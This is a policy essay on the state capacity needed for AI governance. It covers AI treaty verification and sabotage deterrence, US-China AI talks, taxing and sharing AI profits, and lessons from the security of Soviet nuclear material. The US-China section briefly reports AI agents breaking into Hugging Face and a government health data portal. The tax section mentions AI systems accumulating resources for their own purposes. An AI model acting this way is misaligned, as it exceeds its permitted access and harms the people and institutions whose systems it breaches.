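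Nuclear safeguards are an imperfect model for an AI treaty, which would above all have to bind the United States and China. The standard safeguards agreement binds countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while these two only volunteer some civilian facilities, from which the IAEA selects a few. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Even the United States had to build the capacity to inspect, and the Pentagon set up a new agency for the work several months before the treaty took effect.

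### An obligation on every state

In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all countries, whether or not they have joined a treaty, to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Countries must also account for weapons materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports. An AI treaty would need similar obligations if dangerous models became cheap enough for small groups to build.

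The Council could create the duty in a day, but many governments had no office to carry it out. First reports were due within six months. By 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one. That is a good result for reporting but much weaker evidence of control, because a country can report an export law without having a customs officer who can recognise the goods it covers. The committee that oversees the resolution records which measures exist but generally does not test whether they work.

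Its reviews have found that countries have more often banned weapons than set up systems to account for and secure the materials, and that controls on biological materials have lagged behind those on nuclear ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because a parliament needs only lawyers to pass a ban, whereas securing a laboratory requires an inventory, guards and repeated visits.

The committee has a small group of experts and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. It cannot impose penalties of its own. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had a dedicated fund to help developing countries comply, and an AI treaty that asked poor states to register chips would probably need something similar. Money would not help if a government prefers to leave its controls weak, perhaps because it earns revenue from the data centres. The committee can't reliably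 tell from the reports it receives whether a country's controls are weak by choice or because it lacks staff.

### What outsiders can see

Foreign governments can gather some evidence beyond a country's declarations. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, and infrared imaging can pick up its heat. Someone with access to electricity records can estimate how many chips it might hold. According to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published how often they would raise a false alarm.

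Such methods are less useful for smaller sites. The 5,000 missing chips in the earlier example would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as a modest commercial data centre or a medium-sized factory. This assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. Sixteen chips would draw about as much as a few electric ovens.

Software can recognise AI training more accurately with readings from inside the data centre. Ansari cites a classifier that did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But those readings came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. The host government would also have to make the operator hand over the readings. Chips that measure their own use could eventually help, but nobody has a working prototype for this purpose.

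Outsiders who suspect a site of violating the agreement have little power over it beyond asking questions, publishing images and imposing sanctions. The host government can get a warrant the same day, copy the logs, question the engineers, confiscate the chips and put someone on trial. A treaty can therefore rely on foreign observation to monitor the largest sites if the host will act on what foreigners find. For small sites and research, foreign observation does not replace even a mediocre local investigator.

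### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think countries could restrain one another without inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each country would expect this, none would try.

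"Superintelligence Strategy" describes threats that escalate in stages. A rival starts with espionage and covert interference in a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally to physical attack. The paper recommends that governments make this sequence of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. It argues that this form of deterrence already exists to some extent, because frontier projects are vulnerable to attack.

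The scheme is attractive because the threatening state needs no consent from the other side, no domestic law in the target country and no honest accounts. But it relies heavily on intelligence services, which have to find the project, which may be in an ordinary data centre, learn what its staff are trying to build, and judge how close it is to success. A satellite image would not show an algorithm that makes training ten times cheaper. The American government had difficulty judging Fable even after reviewing it before release, so it would presumably struggle more with a secret Chinese model.

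A simple calculation shows why judgement matters so much. Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large projects is dangerous. An intelligence service recognises 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative. The chance that an alarm is right is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent.

A government that attacked on every alarm would hit a harmless project seven times out of ten, and the other side might retaliate each time. If it waited for better evidence, it might attack too late.

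The saboteur also has to keep succeeding, because a developer with saved copies to restart from may lose only a few weeks to a ruined training run. The computer worm Stuxnet took years to prepare and is thought to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at a single Iranian plant around 2009, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A physical attack on data centres would do longer-lasting damage but could start a war.

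Deterrence by sabotage also depends partly on a capable host government. The threat works on a government that can stop its own developers. If a private company or a military unit carries on without the leaders' knowledge, threatening the leaders achieves little until they find out and can enforce an order. Very few countries have services able to carry out such attacks, so everyone else would depend on the judgement of two or three governments.

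Sabotage fits better as a last resort behind an agreement. Under MIRI's proposal, coalition members could disrupt a superintelligence project if sanctions failed. With an agreement in place, intelligence services could check their findings against declarations and inspections, and a suspected country could use them to clear itself. The services would still have to be good, but they would raise fewer alarms that no other evidence supported.

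### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are far from either arrangement. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "super intelligence" or AI.

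Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side and had ambitious plans for the next meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

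Bessent said after the talks that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

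Neither government seems to have announced by late November that the incident channel was working. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

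Even this modest channel requires each government to build capacity at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to warn each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia's government says one got into a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

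Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate models are not the ones with the power to decide. On the American side, Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff for AI. China has several ministries and security agencies interested in AI, but no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

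The AI talks that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024 support this argument. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the dialogue did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the dialogue without support from a technical agency. Politicians may deserve more of the blame, since a new president can also drop a well-staffed dialogue.

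Political will is scarce. Chatham House considers binding coordination difficult or impossible under present conditions, and thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. But an incident channel requires much less will than a treaty, because it limits nobody's research and both presidents have already endorsed it. If the channel still has no staff after the Miami summit, rivalry will be a less convincing excuse than it would be for a failed ban.

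Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place for the United States and China to start technical exchanges, because neither country wants knowledge of these weapons to reach third parties. The United States has people who could take part. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. China lists the same kinds of misuse in its AI safety framework, but it would still have to decide which institution should send experts and how much they could promise.

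## Taxing AI profits and paying people

Nearly all governments tax companies and pay some of the money to households, whereas few have inspected a data centre. Plans to share the profits of AI can therefore use existing tax and benefit offices, at least in rich countries, and those offices have a long record of performance.

The table shows who handles each step from taxing profits to paying households in the United States and in Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people. The tax base is whatever the government taxes, and assessing a company means working out what it owes. The last three entries for Togo describe emergency payments the country made in 2020.

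| Step | United States | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Define the tax base | Congress, with detailed rules from the Treasury | National Assembly |
| Assess and collect | Internal Revenue Service | Togolese Revenue Office |
| Identify recipients | Tax, pension or state unemployment offices | Electoral commission's voter register |
| Pay | Treasury or state governments | Two mobile phone operators |
| Limit fraud | Paying agencies and inspectors general | Voter ID check at registration |

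Losses at each step multiply. Suppose AI companies owe $100 billion in a year. The tax office assesses 80 per cent of that and collects 90 per cent of what it assesses. The paying agency reaches 85 per cent of eligible people, and 90 per cent of its payments are correct. (All these figures are illustrative.) The amount that arrives is

$100bn × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ $55bn.

Of the missing $45 billion, the companies keep $28 billion. About $11 billion belongs to people the agency failed to reach, and about $6 billion goes out in wrong payments. The agency could share the $11 billion among the people it did reach, but those it missed would still get nothing. Raising assessment from 80 to 90 per cent would deliver slightly more money than eliminating every wrong payment, although fraud usually attracts the most attention.

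### Choosing what to tax

Governments raise much of their money from wages, so AI that replaces workers would shrink the tax base just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how far this could go. If L is labour's share of national output and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise, the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

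L ÷ (1 + εL).

With ε at 0.5 (an illustrative value) and labour's share at two-thirds, roughly where it is now, the ceiling on wage-tax revenue is 50 per cent of output. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, the ceiling would be about 18 per cent, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 91 per cent. All American taxes currently raise about 25 per cent of output. Korinek and Lockwood add that output might grow so much that wage taxes raised more money than before, even as labour's share shrank. They don't claim that labour's share is certain to collapse.

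They advise taxing consumption instead if AI does most of the work. The United States would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its current taxes. Rates that high give people a strong reason to buy off the books or do things for themselves. The United States also has no national value-added tax (VAT) to build on, so it would have to create one or rely on the states' sales taxes.

Several proposals would tax AI more directly. A token tax would apply to what AI models produce (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only on household use, which a VAT system can separate from business use because businesses reclaim the tax. A compute tax would apply to AI chips. It might be the easiest to administer, since officials can count chips and find large data centres, but Korinek and Lockwood largely reject it for now because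 it discourages investment. They would save it for a later stage, when AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes and human consumption is no longer a large enough tax base.

The economic reasoning is standard, but a weak tax office may have to use whichever tax it can collect. Korinek and Lockwood allow for this by giving capital taxes a supporting role where evasion limits consumption taxes. AI companies would presumably also prefer a tax on their customers to one on their chips. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.

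In theory, the best thing to tax is economic rent, which is profit beyond what a company needed to make an investment worthwhile. Taxing it does not discourage investment, but when an AI company is very profitable, officials can't easily tell whether it has a monopoly or made a risky bet that paid off. A tax on cash flow, which lets companies deduct their whole investment at once, would avoid part of this problem. But the state would have to give relief for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, which could mean paying AI companies in bad years.

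Ordinary corporation tax has a related weakness. Companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, so a developer that borrows heavily to build data centres may report little taxable profit for years while its revenue grows rapidly.

### Promises and shares instead of taxes

Companies could also promise to share future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a binding commitment that companies would sign before any had a serious prospect of enormous profits. A signatory would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It would owe 1 per cent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the slice between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

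They give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the lower slice and $464 billion on the next, or $488 billion. Today the obligation would begin at a profit of somewhat more than $110 billion a year, which only a handful of companies have ever made. The expected cost to a company when it signs is small because the windfall is so unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at about $650 million in today's terms.

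A contract doesn't require a parliamentary majority, but someone still has to audit the profits and sue a company that does not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and strategic accounting, and say that the clause probably cannot solve the problem of companies that deliberately break it. They leave open the question of who would distribute the money, which they defer to later research.

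A company can also renegotiate its promises before it has to pay anything. OpenAI said in 2019 that its first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake and that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the non-profit holds about a quarter of them. The non-profit may still become very rich, but it no longer has a claim on everything above a fixed limit.

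A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to residents. The fund would gain as any other shareholder does, so officials would not have to argue with each company about its taxable profit. Korinek and Lockwood also value such funds as insurance, since the shares would do best in the scenario where wage taxes raise the least revenue. But market prices already include the profits investors expect, so the fund would capture a windfall only if it bought early or the state obtained the shares cheaply. A government that relies partly on AI dividends may also hesitate to halt a dangerous model.

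Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state's revenue department checks applications every year to confirm that applicants live there, so even a universal payment needs an office that keeps a list of who is eligible.

In Washington, sharing AI profits has so far been a lower priority than security. According to Mint, the president's new Super Intelligence Force is meant to plan responses to AI-enabled threats. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the income tax, the welfare state and VAT were all responses to major economic shifts, and that some came late.

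### Collecting from companies that can move their profits

A company can often choose where to report its profits, for example by placing its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Governments negotiated a global minimum tax through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to remove the advantage of doing this. The tax applies to corporate groups with an annual turnover of at least €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent in each country where they operate. More than 60 countries had put it into law by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

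Suppose an AI company reports €1 billion of profit in a country where it pays 5 per cent. The shortfall is ten percentage points, or €100 million, before an allowance for local staff and equipment. That country can collect the shortfall through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the tax may go to the parent company's home country or, if that country doesn't collect it either, to other countries where the group operates.

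Since January 2026, the second and third of these collectors can no longer charge groups that have an American parent and opt out. CFO Dive reports that 147 countries agreed to the exemption after the US Treasury argued that America's own tax on foreign profits already served the same purpose. The exemption is open to any country with suitable tax rules, but EY (2026) says only the United States has qualified. According to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, the negotiators designed the criteria to match existing American policy.

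Most leading frontier developers are American, so the exemption covers many of the profits that a benefit-sharing plan would target. These companies still owe domestic top-up taxes. Ireland, where many American technology companies report their European profits, wrote the exemption into its November finance bill but kept its own top-up tax on these groups (Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026)). Australia, Japan, the UK and many EU countries also have such a tax (Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*). But a low-tax country without one now has less reason to introduce it, because no other country can collect the shortfall under the scheme. Without such a tax, American companies would save whatever the United States' own tax did not reclaim.

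Even a capable tax office can be unable to act. Israel has the accountants to apply its minimum tax, which came into force at the start of 2026, but opposition members of a parliamentary committee have held up the necessary regulations over an unrelated dispute. They want tax relief for several hundred charities in return, as Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* (2026) reports. About 150 multinational companies are waiting for the outcome.

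So far countries have judged for themselves whether their laws meet the common standard. The OECD published a method for peer review in September, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative Reviews* (2026). Reviewers will compare each country's legislation with the model rules, which doesn't test whether its auditors can find hidden profits.

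### The tax tipping point

Poorer countries may lack the tax administration that these plans require. In *Tax Capacity and Growth*, Gaspar, Jaramillo and Wingender (2016) used data on 139 countries from 1965 to 2011 to test whether growth speeds up once a government collects a certain share of national output in tax. They found a threshold at about 12.75 per cent of GDP. After ten years, income per person was 7.5 per cent higher in a country just above the threshold than in one just below it. Data on 30 advanced economies from 1800 to 1980 gave a similar threshold.

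The method tries many possible thresholds, keeps the one that best explains later growth, and compares countries on either side of it. The comparison assumes that countries just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, but countries aren't assigned to a side at random. A country that starts to collect more tax may also have a new government or a better civil service, and growth can itself raise the tax take.

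*State Capacity, Institutions and Growth* (Bellon and Warwick, 2025), an IMF re-test, supports a threshold but puts it at about 10 per cent. Bellon and Warwick suspect the figure fell because many countries have since revised their GDP upwards, which makes the same tax revenue a smaller share of output. A separate machine-learning check gave much less precise estimates, mostly between 10 and 15 per cent. It would therefore be unwise for a government to treat either 12.75 or 10 per cent as a target.

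Bellon and Warwick also followed countries over time and found that those that crossed the threshold had grown no faster beforehand than those that stayed below, which makes a causal effect more plausible. But the gains lasted only where the rise in tax lasted and government effectiveness and the financial system also improved. Countries that crossed briefly and fell back gained little. Six of the 150 countries stayed below the threshold for the whole period, including Nigeria and Bangladesh, which together have around 400 million people.

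The IMF results don't show whether benefit sharing, which would bring in money from abroad, would help such countries in the same way, because they concern taxes that governments raise at home, and Bellon and Warwick left out countries rich in natural resources. Payments from an AI fund might resemble oil revenue more than the taxes a better tax office would collect, and could even leave rulers less dependent on their taxpayers.

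### Paying quickly in a rich country

American unemployment benefits during the pandemic are an example of a rich country having to pay a great many people at once. State governments run the system under federal rules. In March 2020 Congress raised the payments and extended them to people such as the self-employed, who normally don't qualify. The federal and state governments paid out about $900 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, according to MeriTalk (2023).

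GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that between $100 billion and $135 billion of this, or 11 to 15 per cent, went to fraud. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and used a statistical model to estimate the total. The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model probably overestimates the fraud (Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023)). GAO stood by its range but said nobody will ever know the full extent.

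States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023 and recovered $1.2 billion. Even by an earlier GAO estimate of $60 billion in total fraud, they had found less than a tenth of it. Recovering fraudulent payments is much harder than stopping them beforehand.

GAO attributes the problem to long-standing weaknesses in the system, record demand and the rush to set up new programmes. Many states' computers were too old to easily pay each worker a percentage of former wages, and Congress settled on a flat extra $600 a week. The law also at first let the self-employed certify their own eligibility for the new programme, and they had no employer whose records an official could check. A person with a list of stolen identities could apply in several states at once.

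Congress chose speed over checks, which was defensible when millions of people had lost their wages in a few weeks. The cuts it made in June 2023 are harder to defend. As part of a deal on the national debt, Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars from the roughly $1.4 billion that the Labor Department had allocated to help states improve their systems, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

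An AI dividend for every resident would avoid some of the trouble of verifying claims, because nobody would have to prove a job loss. A payment only for workers displaced by AI would add to that trouble, because officials would have to determine why each applicant lost a job. In 2020, they often failed to verify that applicants were real people. Even employers may not know why a job was lost, since a company that adopts AI may also be losing customers.

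### Paying quickly in a poor country

Togo had far less to work with. More than half its people lived below the international poverty line, its last census was in 2011, and it had no register of poor households. Yet it launched a cash programme called Novissi on 8 April 2020, about a month after its first Covid cases. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe the programme in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) and evaluate its later, rural phase, which some of them helped to design.

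The first phase paid informal workers around Lomé, the capital. Applicants dialled in from a basic phone and entered their voter ID, and the system looked up their home district and occupation in a voter register that the government had updated in 2019. Those who qualified received about $20 a month through their phones. The system recorded 4.4 million registration attempts on the first day, and about 510,000 people eventually received money.

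The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, whom the occupation rule did not identify well. With the charity GiveDirectly, it used wealth estimates based on satellite images to choose the 100 poorest cantons, or small districts. Researchers surveyed several thousand phone users there and trained a model to recognise patterns of calling and texting associated with poverty. The model then used phone company records to estimate how poor the other subscribers were, and the programme had money for the poorest 29 per cent.

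Aiken and colleagues estimate that the model missed 53 per cent of the people it was supposed to find. Choosing whole prefectures would have missed 61 per cent, whole cantons 67 per cent, and a lottery about 70 per cent. In a simulated national programme, phone data missed 50 per cent of the poorest, whereas a well-calibrated household questionnaire would have missed 37 per cent. But Togo would have needed a full social register to use the questionnaire, and it could not build one during the pandemic. The mistakes were also less harmful than they might appear, because many of the people who got money by mistake in these cantons were poor too.

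The model was only one of six obstacles between a poor person and the money.

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Have a voter ID | 83–98% |
| Have access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Have used the SIM card recently | 72–97% |
| Try to register | 35–46% |
| Complete the registration | 72% |
| Be correctly identified as poor by the model | 47% |

Multiplying these figures together, as if the obstacles were unrelated, implies that the money reached only 4 to 13 per cent of the intended recipients. The true share must be higher because the obstacles overlap. Someone without a phone, for example, can't try to register and so is counted twice. More than half of eligible people never tried to register. A better algorithm wouldn't help them, but more radio advertising or visits to villages might.

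Novissi shows that a poor state can pay people quickly with borrowed tools if it already has the data and institutions those tools need. The satellite estimates and machine learning came from outside, but Togo supplied a recent voter register, a statistics office that could run surveys, and ministers who wanted the programme to work. The two phone operators supplied their records and a payment network. A country without a usable register, or where the phone network covers only the cities, could not copy this by hiring the same researchers.

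The tools also go out of date. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the method's precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly enough to cancel its advantage over choosing recipients by district. A permanent AI dividend that relied on this method would need new surveys every year or so.

More money would make the task simpler. The rural programme had $4 million for about 154,000 registered people, or $26 each if it had paid all of them. Aiken and colleagues calculate that concentrating the money on the poorest did more good. Paying every person in Togo $20 a month would cost about $1.9 billion a year, nearly 500 times the programme's budget. An AI fund of that size could pay everyone without using the poverty model, but it would still have to find the people who have no phone or voter ID.

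### Getting the money across borders

AI profits arise mostly in a few countries, but the people who might lose work or bargaining power live in every country. O'Keefe and colleagues think the main advantage of their clause over taxation is that a company can pay people anywhere, whereas a parliament usually spends tax revenue at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise lists avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging countries as one reason to share AI profits.

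The minimum tax does little about this. It determines which government may collect from an undertaxed subsidiary, but a country where millions of people use an AI service gets nothing if the company has no subsidiary there. VAT works better because it is charged where the customer is, and many countries already make foreign sellers of digital services register for it. However, a country whose residents spend little on AI will raise little, and those residents may pay the tax through higher prices.

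Wider reforms are still under negotiation. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that members of the OECD's tax forum have asked for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy. The UN is considering rules against profit shifting. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, estimates in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) that governments could gain $394 billion from such rules. It says the EU and the UK oppose them, although they would be among the biggest winners.

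If the US government collected the tax revenue, Congress would still have to vote to send some of it abroad, and someone would have to run the transfers. The United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, in 2025 and moved what remained to the State Department. It therefore has fewer people who know how to run a cash programme overseas, and the closure suggests weak political will to pay for one.

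The sums are also small when divided among everyone in the world. The $55 billion from the leakage example would come to about $7 a year for each of the world's 8 billion people. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $69 a year, or around three and a half of Novissi's monthly payments.

The money could go directly to people or to their governments. A government can spend it on things that no household can buy alone, such as a clinic or a power line, and may strengthen its own agencies by doing so. But officials can also steal the money or use it to reward their supporters, and an outside fund may learn of this only years later. Direct payments pass through fewer officials, and a fund can phone a sample of recipients to ask whether the money arrived. But these payments don't help a state run its schools or courts.

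Direct payment also depends on the host state more than its name suggests. In Togo, GiveDirectly worked with the government, using its register and records from phone companies that it licenses. An outside body cannot make a phone company hand over its records, and a hostile government can refuse it entry. Direct payment is therefore most useful where a government lacks capacity but will cooperate, or where ministers are corrupt but see some advantage in letting foreigners pay their citizens. Where the government is honest but short of staff, some of the money may be better spent on the register, so that the next programme doesn't have to rely on phone records to estimate who is poor.

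## What happened to controls when states weakened

States can lose capacity, sometimes within months. An AI control that must last for decades would have to survive budget crises, waves of resignations and perhaps the collapse of the government that set it up. Controls on nuclear material and ozone-destroying chemicals have been through upheavals like these, and American technical agencies went through a milder one in 2025.

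### Nuclear stores after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its successor states inherited a stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. Bunn (2000), in *The Next Wave*, puts the stock at about 1,350 tonnes. Roughly 700 tonnes were inside weapons, and the rest was in nearly 400 buildings at more than 50 sites.

Soviet planners had designed security at nuclear sites for a closed country. They worried about Western spies rather than thieves among the staff, who had good pay, high status and the KGB watching them. Few sites had detectors at the doors to catch someone leaving with uranium. Workers closed containers with wax seals, which anyone with the right stamp could break and replace. Few sites had accurate, current measurements of what they held, because they kept accounts mainly for finance and production.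 The records were already poor before the collapse, but this mattered much more once pay stopped and the borders opened.

Security at Russian nuclear sites was especially poor after the country's financial crisis of August 1998. In a memo for Harvard's Belfer Center, Bunn listed incidents from that autumn. Guards left their posts to look for food, and others would not patrol because they had no winter uniforms. Some sites lost their alarms and cameras when the electricity company cut off their power over unpaid bills. American visitors to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow saw an unguarded building that held 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The institute could not afford a guard at $200 a month. Private security firms had also hired away reliable guards whose pay was uncertain, according to the National Academies.

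Bunn documents these thefts and losses:

| Date | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Luch plant, Podolsk | 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium |
| July 1993 | Andreeva Guba naval base | 1.8 kg of uranium, 36% enriched |
| November 1993 | Sevmorput shipyard, near Murmansk | 4.5 kg of uranium, just over 19% enriched |
| August 1994 | Munich, on a plane from Moscow | More than 360 g of plutonium |
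| December 1994 | Prague | 2.73 kg of uranium, 87.7% enriched |
| Between 1993 and 1997 | Sukhumi, Georgia | 2 kg of uranium, 90% enriched, never found |
| 1998 (attempt) | Chelyabinsk region | 18.5 kg, almost certainly uranium or plutonium |

The completed thefts add up to about 12.5 kilograms of uranium, some of it far below weapon grade. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the known losses were small. But the list is probably incomplete. Bunn cites a 1995 analysis by the Russian nuclear regulator, which found that insiders had taken part in every theft it examined and that no security or accounting system had detected any of them. The same systems would presumably have missed other thefts too.

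Lack of money explains only part of this, because the state also ranked guards below other things. Bunn estimates that paying guards at every site $500 a month would have cost a little over $250 million a year. Russia was earning more than $600 million a year by selling uranium from dismantled warheads to the United States. Yet an official from the regulator told parliament that the government had provided only 20 per cent of the planned budget for protecting nuclear material.

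The warheads themselves stayed under control. The military had already cut its warhead storage sites from 500 in the late Soviet period, and 65 to 80 were left by 2000. A professional force of about 30,000 ran them, screened its people and required at least three people for any work on a weapon. Officers took regular inventories, which are easy when a store holds about 100 large objects. The CIA judged in 1996 that warhead security was still effective, although it found that none of the sites handling loose nuclear material was adequately protected. Despite many rumours, Bunn knew of no confirmed theft of a warhead.

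This part of the system kept working mostly because of its own people and routines, but it also had outside help. By the late 1990s, American aid for warhead security was apparently twice the force's own budget. In October 1998 the force's commander said that his troops had been paid only up to July, and that he was helping officers get potatoes and vegetables for the winter. Bunn's view that the patriotism of nuclear workers probably prevented a catastrophe is plausible, but a government can't rely on such patriotism when it makes plans.

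### What American money bought

Congress created the main aid programme in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed it, and it began with up to $400 million from the defence budget. Over 25 years the Defense Department spent more than $10 billion on it, including work in other parts of the world. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* gives figures for the main nuclear work:

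| Purpose | Fiscal years | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia | 1993–2014 | 1,774 |
| The same in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus | 1993–2015 | 662 |
| Security at Russian warhead stores | 1995–2011 | About 840 |
| Safer transport of warheads | 1992–2011 | 409 |
| A Russian store for material from old warheads | 1992–2001 | 484 |

The Energy Department spent another $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 on a programme to protect nuclear material, which also covered many countries outside the former Soviet Union.

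More than half of the $4.2 billion in the table paid for destroying weapons systems rather than guarding them. Destruction suited a donor because Americans could count the pieces and destroyed missiles needed no guards. By 31 May 2013 the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 of roughly 13,300 warheads and destroy 33 of 48 ballistic missile submarines, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme. The promise of aid also helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, perhaps the programme's most important result. The programme found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022).

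Outsiders were much slower at protecting what remained. Bunn expected that by the end of 2000 modern security would cover only about a sixth of Russia's loose material. The two governments did not agree on access to the warhead stores until 2003, and the Americans finished the security work there in 2008, 17 years after the Soviet collapse. New equipment was also little use without people to run it. In 1998 some sites left American alarms switched off because they had no money for maintenance, and guards at others cut the cables because false alarms annoyed them.

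Russia's own economic recovery helped in ways that aid could not. By early 1999 the emergency at the atomic energy ministry's sites had largely eased, because the banks were working again and the weaker rouble made the ministry's export income go further at home. Higher oil prices then improved the government's finances over the rest of the year. As Russia grew richer, it also became less willing to let Americans in. It let the agreement behind the Pentagon's programme lapse in June 2013, and in late 2014 it refused further American help in securing its nuclear material. By then foreigners had lost much of their ability to check how the Russian state used the capacity it had regained.

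### Closing Russia's CFC factories

Russia's chemical industry was easier for outsiders to deal with. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and foam. Industrialised countries had to end nearly all CFC production by 1996, but Russia could not. The other parties restricted its exports of these chemicals but also recommended funding to help it comply.

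The treaty's own fund could not pay, because it served only developing countries. According to an evaluation for the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, the facility opened a separate programme for former communist countries in 1995. Ten governments committed $19 million towards closing the factories, on top of $10 million from the facility (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*). Most of the money was for seven enterprises that could make about 140,000 tonnes a year, so the donors paid roughly $200 per tonne of annual capacity.

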